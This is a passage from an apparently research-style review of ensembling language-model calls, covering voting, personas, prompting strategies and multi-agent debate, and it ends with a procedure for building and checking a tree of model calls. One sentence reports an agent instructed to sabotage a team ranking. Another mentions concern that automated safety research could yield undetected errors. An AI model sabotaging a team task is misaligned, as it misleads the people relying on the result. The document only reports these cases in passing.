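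Models whose replies shared fewer patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answers on each of ten unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest. Differences in the replies' meaning did not further help predict these shared errors. Under majority vote, teams of five chosen by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams, and slightly more right ones. The measure doesn't require an answer key, so a builder can use it to shortlist models before testing them on questions with known answers.

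### When asking the same model again helps

Asking the same model repeatedly works well when the correct answers agree and the wrong ones differ from each other. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the GSM8K problems with one call and 74.4% with a vote among 40 calls.

Averaging estimates can also work well when a model's answers vary a lot between calls. On the 15 container questions in the Fermi study, calls to gpt-oss-20b had an error correlation of 0.194. Thirty calls were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones and reduced the error by 21.7%. The median model's error fell by 2.1% on the same questions, so a builder can't assume that averaging will help one model on a task because it helped another.

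The Fermi study did not test extended reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3 without changing the weights. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it.

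This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models solved in fewer than half of their attempts, which a vote is likely to get wrong, from 37% to 14%. Across eight models, replacing one call with a vote among eight calls removed about a quarter of the errors on the mathematics set, with or without reasoning. The reasoning models gained only about one percentage point from this, because they already solved around 95% of the problems. On four other sets of questions, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

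Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, using seven methods on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

Voting can also make answers less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that on most problems in a hard science test, a vote among 64 calls to a small model was less likely to be right than a single call. The overall score did not necessarily fall by as much, since gains on other problems can offset the losses.

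Long tasks pose a further difficulty for agents, which are models that take many steps and use tools, because a wrong first step can send the whole run in the wrong direction. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote among three runs raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points, compared with the 5 to 17 points reported for ordinary reasoning questions. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better, raising accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but it left about 40% of tasks unanswered.

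This result is more encouraging than Huang and colleagues' finding that agreement among small post-trained models was almost useless as a sign of truth. But the models and tasks were quite different, and even here all three runs agreed on a wrong answer in 5.5% to 10% of tasks. A builder who wants to use agreement as a filter therefore needs to test it on their own model and task.

For other errors, changing the input is more promising than repeating the query. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Llama model predict how Americans had voted from descriptions of them. The models were right about 85% of individuals, but their estimates of some groups' vote shares were wrong by 10 points or more. Repeating the queries did not reduce these errors. Removing gender from the descriptions cut Claude's largest error for a gender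 group by 42% without lowering its accuracy on individuals.

### The case for teams that differ

These studies mostly test whether a group can agree on the right answer to a fixed question. A group may be more valuable for finding ideas that no member would have found alone. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue on these grounds that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from one extremely capable model.

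They give three reasons. Members who approach a problem differently search more of the possible solutions, and one member can make progress where another is stuck. A diverse group is also slower to settle on an early answer that looks good. Finally, some members can be careful while others pursue unlikely ideas, and one investigator would find it hard to do both at once.

Their example of the second benefit is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. For decades, most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. A majority vote among researchers in 1960 would have rejected it. The example therefore supports pursuing several lines of work separately, rather than asking many models and taking the most popular answer.

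Singer and Garzino Demo rely on mathematical models and the history of science rather than experiments with AI teams. They argue that the benefits come from the structure of difficult problems and so should apply to AI as much as to people. That is reasonable, but it depends on having agents that approach problems differently. Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar replies, so adding models from more companies may not produce the varied team that the argument requires. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that current multi-agent systems do not fully provide one.

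## Giving each copy a different persona or strategy

A builder with only one good model can try to make its copies differ by changing the prompt. One prompt might begin "You are a country doctor" and another "You are a health economist". A third might include instructions to look for reasons a plan would fail, and a fourth to work backwards from the desired result. Each copy answers the same question without seeing the other replies. The software then averages the replies, takes a vote, or passes them all to the parent.

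Giving each copy a different opening is meant to make the model draw on different parts of what it learned. A base model should give more weight to authors who would write the way its prompt opens. An assistant has a default character, according to the persona selection model, but a prompt may still call up others. If so, a copy prompted as a doctor and one prompted as an economist might overlook different things.

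### What people gain from a second viewpoint

Part of the case for personas comes from experiments on people. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. The first guesses were typically off by about 130 years. Half of the students then assumed that each guess was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was too high or too low, and guessed again. The other half guessed again without these steps.

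Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% for students who had reconsidered and by 0.3% for those who had not. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced the error by 7.1%. The gains were larger where the two guesses more often fell on opposite sides of the true date, so that their errors partly cancelled. This happened 13.6% of the time for students who had reconsidered, 7.9% for those who had not, and 17.6% for guesses from two different students.

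Later work made the benefit less certain. When White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with another measure of accuracy, reconsidering had no advantage over guessing again. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, defended their original measure but accepted that the advantage depends on which measure is used.

In a related technique that is even closer to a persona prompt, people make their second guess from the viewpoint of a friend whose opinions are very different from their own. Van de Calseyde and Efendić reported in 2022 that this improved accuracy, but Fiechter, in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed their data and argued that the gain was spurious. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, then ran larger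 experiments with 120 questions. In the first, taking the friend's viewpoint lowered the correlation between a person's two guesses from 0.74 to 0.33, but the average of the two was not clearly more accurate than with an ordinary second guess. A nearly identical second experiment showed a modest improvement. Overall, the technique improved accuracy on difficult questions and reduced it on easy ones.

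Difficulty matters because a larger error in the first guess leaves more room for a second guess to help. Suppose someone's first guess for the 500-kilogram ox is 440. Averaging it with a second guess reduces the error if the second guess is anywhere between 440 and 680. If the first guess is 495, the second must be between 495 and 515 to help, and a guess from a very different viewpoint will probably miss that range.

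The preprint *From inner diversity to outer crowds* found that human crowds whose members followed different instructions were no more accurate than crowds whose members all followed the best single instruction. This is the human result most relevant to a team of model calls, because it compares whole crowds.

Some of the human benefit also can't carry over to isolated calls. People who guess twice tend to stay close to their first guess, and Herzog and Hertwig, in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, describe both waiting and reconsidering as ways to weaken its influence. A fresh call contains no earlier guess, so a new viewpoint can help only if it leads the model to use different knowledge.

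### Silicon samples

Simulated opinion surveys provide the other part of the case. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real participants in American election surveys, with details such as age, race and political party. Its answers reproduced many of the corresponding groups' patterns of opinion and voting. The researchers called these simulated respondents "silicon samples". GPT-3 was a base model, and a backstory should shift a base model towards particular authors.

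The finding has only partly held up. Models can still predict many individuals' choices from a description, but both Qi and colleagues and Jang and colleagues found large errors in group totals. Post-training may partly explain this, since it makes models slightly worse at predicting people.

Even a perfect silicon sample might not make a good team. A hundred simulated voters could disagree about taxes in the same proportions as real voters and still all underestimate the weight of an ox, so the average of their guesses would also be too low.

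### What has to change for a team to benefit

A persona can change a reply's tone and opinions, the facts or methods the model uses, and which questions it answers wrongly. It can change one of these without changing the others. If a pirate and a professor both wrongly say that the ox weighs 440 kilograms, their replies differ in tone but contain the same error. A range of opinions can help someone learn what different people would prefer, but it does not make a factual answer more accurate.

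A new fact or method, such as a chemist's question about moles, can help even if only one call produces it, as long as the parent reads every reply.

Voting and averaging work only if the calls make different mistakes. If a chemist persona and the default assistant each get some questions right that the other gets wrong, a team can use each to correct the other. But if the chemist makes all of the assistant's mistakes and some of its own, the two will disagree more often without the team becoming more accurate.

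### An advocate, an expert and a sceptic

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) measured how closely the errors of three personas agreed. All three were copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, and they judged whether evidence supported a claim in 1,950 examples from six data sets. A sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim.

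Over all the data, the correlation between errors was 0.858 for the advocate and expert, 0.645 for the sceptic and expert, and 0.516 for the sceptic and advocate. The average is 0.67, which by the earlier formula makes the team equivalent to roughly 1.3 independent judges.

The sceptic's errors were less like the advocate's on two data sets, with correlations of 0.288 on claims from Wikipedia and 0.375 on scientific claims. Ji calls these data sets harder, but the team was right about 81% and 77% of the time on them. The sceptic added the least variety on the data set where the team did worst. The correlation there was 0.983, the team was right about 50% of the time, and it accepted hardly any of the claims it should have accepted.

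The correlations do not show how much difference the personas made, because Ji did not test three copies without personas. The copies also discussed each claim. If the correlations are between verdicts given after that discussion, reading one another's arguments may have made those verdicts more alike.

The voting rule also lost some of the benefit of including a sceptic. Any two matching verdicts settled the case, and the sceptic could veto a claim only when there was no majority. Since the advocate and expert usually erred on the same claims, they could outvote the sceptic where its judgement was most useful.

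Giving the copies different stances may add little. Suppose three copies always agree on how well a claim is supported, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the advocate accepts claims rated at least 30, the expert at least 50 and the sceptic at least 70. They will disagree about claims rated between 30 and 70, but the majority verdict will always match the expert's, so the other two calls contribute nothing.

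Better wording did not overcome this limit. Ji used an automated method to rewrite the persona prompts, then tested seven new versions on 120 fresh claims. The original prompts got 64 right and the best version got 71. All seven additional correct answers were on claims where the original team had given no verdict. Every version failed on the remaining 49 claims, so combining them could not have helped. The improvement seems to have come from giving verdicts more often, not from judging the evidence better.

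### The cost of using a persona at all

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) asked whether varied personas are better than similar ones. They tested 23 small open-weight models with 50 mostly eccentric personas, including a pirate captain, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a Zen master who communicates in riddles. Each team had three copies of one model. The copies answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, then voted.

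To measure diversity, the researchers fed each persona's description to the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity. A trio of personas counted as diverse if their patterns pointed in very different directions. For every model, they ranked all 19,600 possible trios by diversity and tested 11, ranging from the most similar to the most diverse.

Adding personas at all caused the largest loss. Teams with the most similar trios of personas scored lower than teams without personas, by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 points on academic questions and 7.3 points on common-sense questions. Switching from the most similar trio to the most diverse one left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly, by 2.9 points on the academic questions.

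The diverse persona teams were right 81.9% of the time, averaged over these three sets and a set of arithmetic problems. A single plain call scored 80.4%, but a vote among nine isolated plain calls, which used as many replies as the persona teams, scored 84.8%. A builder who compared the persona teams only with a single call would wrongly conclude that the personas had helped.

The comparison with plain teams is slightly flawed because the persona teams ran at a temperature of 1.0, while the plain teams used a range from 0.5 to 1.0. The difference in temperature probably explains little of the gap, since the same change made almost no difference to votes among isolated calls.

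The reason diversity helped slightly is less clear. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that similar personas add the same bias to every answer, while diverse ones add different biases that partly cancel. But copies with more diverse personas did not disagree more in the first round, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The study did not report error correlations, which would have tested the explanation directly.

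Individual models also differed widely from these averages. On the arithmetic problems, diverse personas lowered the accuracy of a team of Ministral-3-8B copies from 96% to 54% but raised a Phi-4 team's accuracy from 66% to 93%. Personas reduced overall accuracy less for more capable models. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the study, the persona teams beat plain voting by 4 points on the academic questions and 2 points on the common-sense ones. With 100 questions in each set, these gains could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that personas would hurt today's much stronger models as much.

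### Different strategies for the same problem

Assigning a strategy might have more effect than assigning a persona, because a strategy changes how the model reaches its answer. Nitarach tested this in the olympiad mathematics competition, where eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b with the same standard prompt scored an average of 39.3 out of 50. Nitarach also tried prompts with three strategies: beginning with small cases, working backwards from the constraints, and identifying the type of problem and recalling the usual techniques. When all eight attempts used the same strategy, the scores were 37, 39 and 36.

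The table compares three mixed teams with the average of those scores, weighted by how many attempts used each prompt.

| Prompts used in the eight attempts | Score out of 50 | Weighted average of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| 5 standard, 1 of each alternative | 40 | 38.6 |
| 3 standard, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 by type | 40 | 38.2 |
| 2 of each | 38 | 37.8 |

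Each mixed team scored slightly above the weighted average, as we would expect if variety helped a little. But the alternative prompts were weaker than the standard one, and that loss seems to have roughly cancelled out the benefit of variety. The instructions may also have helped little because the model could already try small cases or work backwards under the standard prompt when a problem called for it.

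Nitarach argues instead that a high temperature had already made the errors unrelated, but this argument relies on the faulty correlation estimates discussed earlier. A more useful test used an equal mixture of strategies at a temperature of 0.5, where prompts should have had more room to add variety. The mixture scored 36, while the standard prompt scored 38 at that temperature.

These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The 21 standard runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and each mixed team ran only once. Another strategy, telling the model to write code first, scored 41 and looked like an improvement until two repeat runs scored 38 and 34. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from these strategies but not a small one.

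The Fermi study produced a more encouraging result. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each model in a team of five a different template for making an estimate. The five methods were to break the quantity into a chain of factors, compare it with something similar of known size, set upper and lower bounds, work back from the units of the answer, and defend every number. The researchers rotated the templates from question to question, so no model always used the same one.

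The team's error fell by 4.6%, and the variance of its shared error fell by about 10%. This combination is worth looking for because extra noise alone cannot produce it. However, the gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six prompt changes. The team also consisted of five different models, so the result may not apply to copies of one model.

Shorter hints had less effect. Adding a line, such as an instruction to start from a national total and scale down, changed the error by less than 1%. Each hint always went to the same model, though, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the hint from that of the model.

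### Testing personas before relying on them

The only way to know whether personas help with a particular job is to test them on questions with known answers that resemble it. A builder with five candidate personas could proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 500 questions and set half aside.
2. On the first half, make 15 plain calls per question and three calls with each persona. Use the same temperature throughout, and keep the calls isolated.
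3. Compare the accuracy of single calls with and without personas.
4. Calculate the error correlation between plain calls, between calls with the same persona, and between calls with different personas.
5. Compare the accuracy of equally large teams of plain and persona calls, then repeat the comparison on the other half of the questions.

The decision to use the personas should depend on team accuracy, and the other two measurements help explain the result. If calls with different personas have almost the same error correlation as calls with one persona, the prompts have probably changed only the style of the answers. If the correlation is much lower, the personas may be supplying different knowledge or just making the answers worse.

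A low correlation can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 out of 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong. One set of personas distracts the model, so that each call also gets wrong a random fifth of the questions it would otherwise get right. Another set contains three specialists, each of whom always gets 80 questions right. All three get the same ten questions wrong, and each gets another ten wrong that the other two get right.

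| Team of three | One call is right | Error correlation | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calls | 80% | 1.00 | 80% |
| Distracting personas | 64% | 0.44 | 72% |
| Specialists | 80% | 0.38 | 90% |

The distracting personas lower the correlation almost as much as the specialists do, but they make the team 8 points worse than it was without them. Voting raises their accuracy from 64% to 72%, which looks like a good result but recovers only part of the accuracy lost by adding the personas.

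The Fermi study had a similar result when Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and had software multiply them. Answers to the same question varied so much more that the error correlation must have fallen, but the team's average error grew by 0.54 powers of ten, a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers that missed by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

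The builder should also compare the mixed team with a team of the same size that uses only the best persona. If the single-persona team does as well, the gain came from a better prompt rather than from variety.

Testing on the second half of the questions guards against choosing personas that were merely lucky. In Ji's experiment, two rewritten sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 practice claims right. On the 120 fresh claims, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, which was worse than the original prompts. Even 250 questions are too few to measure a small difference reliably. If two teams disagree on 10% of them, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of less than 4 points could easily be due to chance.

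If the parent will read the replies for ideas rather than count votes, the test needs a different score. The builder can take past problems for which experts have listed the important considerations, and count how many of those considerations appear in at least one reply. A persona that usually answers worse than the default could still be worth including if it is the only one to ask about moles.

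## Letting the copies discuss, inside one answer or between calls

While a persona prompt is meant to make copies differ before they answer, discussion uses whatever differences they already have. One copy can correct another's mistake, or suggest working in moles when the others had considered only grams. If every copy makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement for discussion to resolve.

Several calls to a model can answer separately, read one another's replies and revise, which researchers call multi-agent debate. A model can also raise objections to its own ideas within a single call, in a long chain of reasoning. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and counted only exchanges between agents as debate, excluding an agent's reflection on its own work. The distinction matters for counting judges because separate calls give separate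 first answers, whose errors a builder can compare, while a chain of reasoning ends in one answer however many points of view appear in it.

### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

The strongest evidence that one call can use several perspectives comes from reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For comparison, they also gave them to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, ordinary assistants built from the same base models.

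Kim and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in the written reasoning: asking and then answering a question, switching to another approach, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the reasoning, they found question-and-answer passages 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in DeepSeek-V3's, and switches of approach 21 points more often. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

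Gemini also divided each text among the perspectives it detected, scored their personalities on a standard questionnaire and described their expertise. For one chemistry problem, it found five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a review on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the paper's charts that reasoning models averaged about 2.9 perspectives per text and the other models about 1.4.

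To test Gemini as the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. Every transcript had at least two real speakers, so the test could not show whether Gemini would split one person's argument with himself into several voices. The personality scores had a weaker check than the other measures, according to the review.

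### Whether the voices improve the answers

To test for cause and effect, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller reasoning model while it worked. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler patterns called features, and chose a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The model played Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 of these problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviours more common.

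It is less clear that the extra voices caused the improvement. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per problem. In Countdown, the model can test every attempt by arithmetic, so more attempts help even if they all come from one point of view. Conversational features in general also had a much smaller effect. A randomly chosen one improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than a randomly chosen feature unrelated to conversation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that features which seem to represent reasoning may just respond to cue words such as "wait".

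In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding it only for right answers and correct layout. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Its outputs also began to include questions to itself and contrasts between opposing ideas, although neither was rewarded. Changes of perspective became more common until about step 160, then less common as the model learned to find answers with fewer of them.

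They also compared models first trained on solutions written as dialogues with models first trained on solutions written in a single voice. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version of Qwen was right about 38% of the time and the single-voice version 28%, but according to the LessWrong review, the two eventually reached almost the same accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gap grew to 40% against 18% at step 150. Dialogue therefore seems to help small models learn to search for answers, but how long the advantage lasts depends on the model.

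### Whether the voices have separate blind spots

None of these experiments measured the errors of individual voices. The chain gives only one final answer, so the voices can't be scored separately. The model also uses the same weights to write every voice, and conditions each one on everything written before it. If those weights don't link a solubility question to moles, the model is as likely to accept an answer in grams when writing as the sceptical checker as it was to propose one when writing as the planner.

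Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for distinct roles in the internal activity of four models. They found a pattern for each of eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, but the patterns overlapped and amounted to only about two to four independent ones. The similar prompts used to find them may explain part of the overlap. The patterns' strength helped predict whether an answer was right, but not clearly better than the strength of randomly chosen patterns did. Adjusting the patterns at selected points raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points in three models and lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth.

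Changing strategy mid-answer doesn't reliably help either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million pieces of written reasoning, mostly from small models, and found an explicit change of strategy in about 6%. On mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it did not. Models may change strategy more often on hard problems, but after adjusting for the problem, accuracy was still about 8 points lower when the strategy changed. Instructing the same model to reconsider worked better, raising its accuracy from 32% to 41% by correcting about 50,600 wrong answers while making about 23,500 right ones wrong.

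Neither study repeated Kim and colleagues' measurements, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used a much stricter definition of a change in perspective, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the two studies do suggest that much of the benefit of inner dialogue could come from extra checking. That would fit Althoubi's finding that extended reasoning left fewer errors but made the remaining wrong answers more likely to match. A builder counting judges should treat a reasoning chain with five voices as one probably better call, not as five calls.

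### Rounds of debate between copies

When the participants are separate calls, researchers can compare their first answers with their last, as Fortuna and Bertalanič did with their Fermi problems. After the isolated first round, each copy twice received its teammates' answers and revised its own. In teams of five, the typical spread among answers to a question fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with exactly the same number on half or more of the questions.

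After debate, the variance of the shared error across questions fell by a median of only 0.9%, and for some models it rose. A team's error after debate was 2.1% lower than a single call's, but debate used fifteen times as much compute. Averaging the team's first answers accounted for about 60% of that reduction in error.

In a second run, Fortuna and Bertalanič had some copies revise their answers without seeing any others. This lowered the team's error by 0.029 powers of ten, compared with 0.021 when copies saw their teammates' answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of answers fell by more than three quarters among copies that saw one another's answers and nearly doubled among those that did not. The small gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from revising, while the agreement seems to come from reading other answers.

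A software fault showed at least one copy a wrong number in 22.5% of the teams, but excluding those teams did not change the main result. All the models had extended reasoning switched off, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning models would argue more effectively.

### What it takes to beat a vote

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories of debate. In one, which Choi and colleagues published in 2025, similar agents adjust their beliefs towards their neighbours' answers. Debate may change how much they agree, but on average it does not change their chance of being right.

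Suppose three copies are each right 60% of the time, independently, and keep switching to a randomly chosen teammate's answer until all three agree. An answer's chance of winning equals its share of the first answers, so the final consensus is right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. A majority vote on the first answers would be right 64.8% of the time, and so would copies that always switched to the majority answer.

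Discussion beats the vote only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. In this example, one copy is right and the other two are wrong on 28.8% of questions. If the right copy persuades the others in a quarter of those cases, and copies that start with a wrong answer never persuade anyone, the group's accuracy rises to 72%. Such an advantage for right answers is plausible for a proof or a calculation, where a reader can check each step, but less so for a judgement about whether a plan is sound.

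Even a perfectly persuasive argument helps only if one of the copies makes it. Unless the discussion produces a new idea, the group's accuracy can't exceed the coverage of its first answers, meaning how often at least one of them is correct. Coverage is lower when the copies' errors are more correlated.

The other theory, by Hu and colleagues, proves that debate can beat a vote under certain assumptions, and two recent papers have tried to create conditions that favour debate. *When Debate Helps* (2026) identifies two requirements, a varied supply of candidate answers and a way of choosing among them that considers whether they can be verified. In tests with two small models and equal computing budgets, agents with complementary proposals sometimes did better than ordinary debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) started from a more varied set of answers and had agents state their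 confidence and take one another's into account. This beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions. The method relies on calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, because a copy that is confidently wrong would mislead the rest.

Ordinary debate among copies rarely meets these conditions. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debating teams without personas beat a single call by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on academic questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But a vote among nine isolated calls did about as well as debate on the mathematics and academic questions, and 2.3 points better on the common-sense ones. Most of the corrections came in the first exchange, so further rounds of debate may add little.

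### When one member knows more

Discussion ought to be most useful when one copy has information that the others lack. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of four agents, some made up of copies of one small model and others combining two models. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their importance for survival after a yacht fire, and only one agent received expert advice. After four rounds of discussion and a vote, the teams' rankings had 56% more error than the informed agent's own ranking, and 59% more when the researchers told the team which agent had the advice.

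Transcripts of the discussions suggest that teams fell behind the informed agent because the other agents often proposed a position between its view and their own instead of accepting its advice. In two of the three ranking tasks, teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more they deferred to the informed agent. Larger teams also fell further behind. Compromising may help protect against bad advice, since teams lost little accuracy when one member was instructed to sabotage the ranking.

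Dividing the information among the agents had mixed effects. In a similar survival task set on the moon, the teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's when one agent held all the advice, and 113% more when each agent held part of it. In a task about a student election, the gap was 99% when one agent knew all the hidden facts about the candidates, and 66% when each agent knew the facts about a different candidate. It fell to 17% once every agent knew who had which information. Post-training may encourage compromise by rewarding agreeable replies, though Pappu and colleagues did not test this. The agents in these tasks were fairly old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

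Pappu and colleagues then gave 100 questions from each of five tests to teams of different models, drawn from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage they answered correctly.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, told who is best on the question | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
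| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams that discussed their answers scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they could have achieved. These figures compare the second column with the last, which assumes that someone always picks a model with the right answer when there is one. The teams scored within 2 points of the best single model on four tests and about 10 points below it on mathematics.

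Discussion did better against voting, beating it on every test and doubling its score on Humanity's Last Exam. With only 100 questions per test, the smallest gains could be due to chance, but this is some of the best evidence that discussion can help. The teams contained models of very different ability, so a strong model could persuade weaker ones that would otherwise have outvoted it. Copies of one model don't differ in ability, so they can't benefit from discussion in this way.

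Teams that were told which member was best on each question did better still, and beat the best single model on four tests. But the researchers identified that member from the answer key, so a builder could not do this for a new question.

### How false agreement shows

The clearest sign of false agreement is that the spread of the copies' answers falls from round to round while their accuracy stays the same. On the Fermi problems, debate removed almost all the spread but lowered the error of a team of five by less than 1%. Someone who saw only the final answers might take five nearly identical numbers as strong confirmation.

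In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on questions with fixed options. They had three copies of one model debate for three rounds, while a comparison group revised its answers alone for three rounds. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy: debate compared with a vote on the first answers | Unanimous wrong answers: debate compared with revising alone |
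|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 (could be chance) | +7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended in agreement, it adopted the majority's first answer 73% to 83% of the time. In those cases debate produced the same answer as a vote, but the final answers no longer showed that one copy had disagreed.

The written arguments can also mislead readers about how the copies reached agreement. Batra and colleagues interrupted copies that had just read their teammates' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among copies that later changed their answers, this immediate answer already matched the final one 49% to 65% of the time, compared with 13% to 35% for copies that revised alone. In many cases, then, the model seems to have chosen its answer first and written the reasoning to justify it. The content of the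 messages still mattered, since in Qwen a teammate's reasoning alone had about twice the influence of its answer alone.

Longer debates removed almost all the remaining independence. Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, the three debating copies ended with an effective number of 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that revised alone. A unanimous verdict after such a debate is therefore little more evidence than one copy's opinion.

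A builder can detect this on questions with known answers by recording spread and accuracy after every round. On new questions, the builder can't measure accuracy, and only the first answers show how far the copies agreed before they influenced one another. If all three copies chose the same option separately, their agreement is at least some evidence for it. If they agreed only after reading one another's replies, their earlier split is the better guide to how uncertain the answer is.

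## Building and checking a tree of model calls

A builder of model-based HCH should measure shared error before connecting the calls, while the copies' answers are still separate. One procedure has five steps:

1. List the jobs in the tree, such as splitting a question, reading a document, estimating a quantity or judging a claim.
2. For each job, collect questions with known answers and put each one to the model in at least two separate calls. Record how often one call is wrong and how often both are.
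3. Choose a source of variety that suits the job.
4. Choose how to combine the replies.
5. Test the finished tree on whole questions with known answers, and compare it with plain calls that cost as much in total. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompts or the kind of question changes.

The table suggests where to start with each job.

| Job | What to measure | Variety to try first | How to combine replies |
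|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one document of many | Mistakes per document | None | Pass on every summary |
| Estimating a quantity | Error correlation and overall bias | Another model of similar accuracy | Average |
| Judging a claim | How often two calls are both wrong | Another model of similar accuracy | Majority vote |
| Searching, with a checker | Coverage | High temperature, several strategies | Keep an answer that passes |
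| Listing considerations | Share of experts' considerations found | Personas, or a request for a range of views | Parent reads every reply |
| Splitting a question | Accuracy of the finished tree | Several proposed splits | One trusted node chooses |

For judging nodes, Ferreira and colleagues gained the most by letting each call reason at length and then taking a vote. Mixing temperatures made no difference, and teams of different models helped only through voting. Step 5 could run into a problem they had with long debate transcripts, which overflowed and made debate look worse than it was until they fixed the fault.

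Splitting is the hardest job to test because few questions come with a known best way to divide them. Ought points out that every worker can act sensibly on the small part they see while the whole computation goes wrong unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues similarly fear that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, even without sabotage. Ought proposes a command that turns the whole tree into data for other workers to inspect. If those workers are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same faults, so a person or a different model should also inspect some splits.

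### An answer that needs ten subanswers

Suppose an answer depends on ten subanswers, all of which must be right. If each is right 95% of the time, the tree is right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

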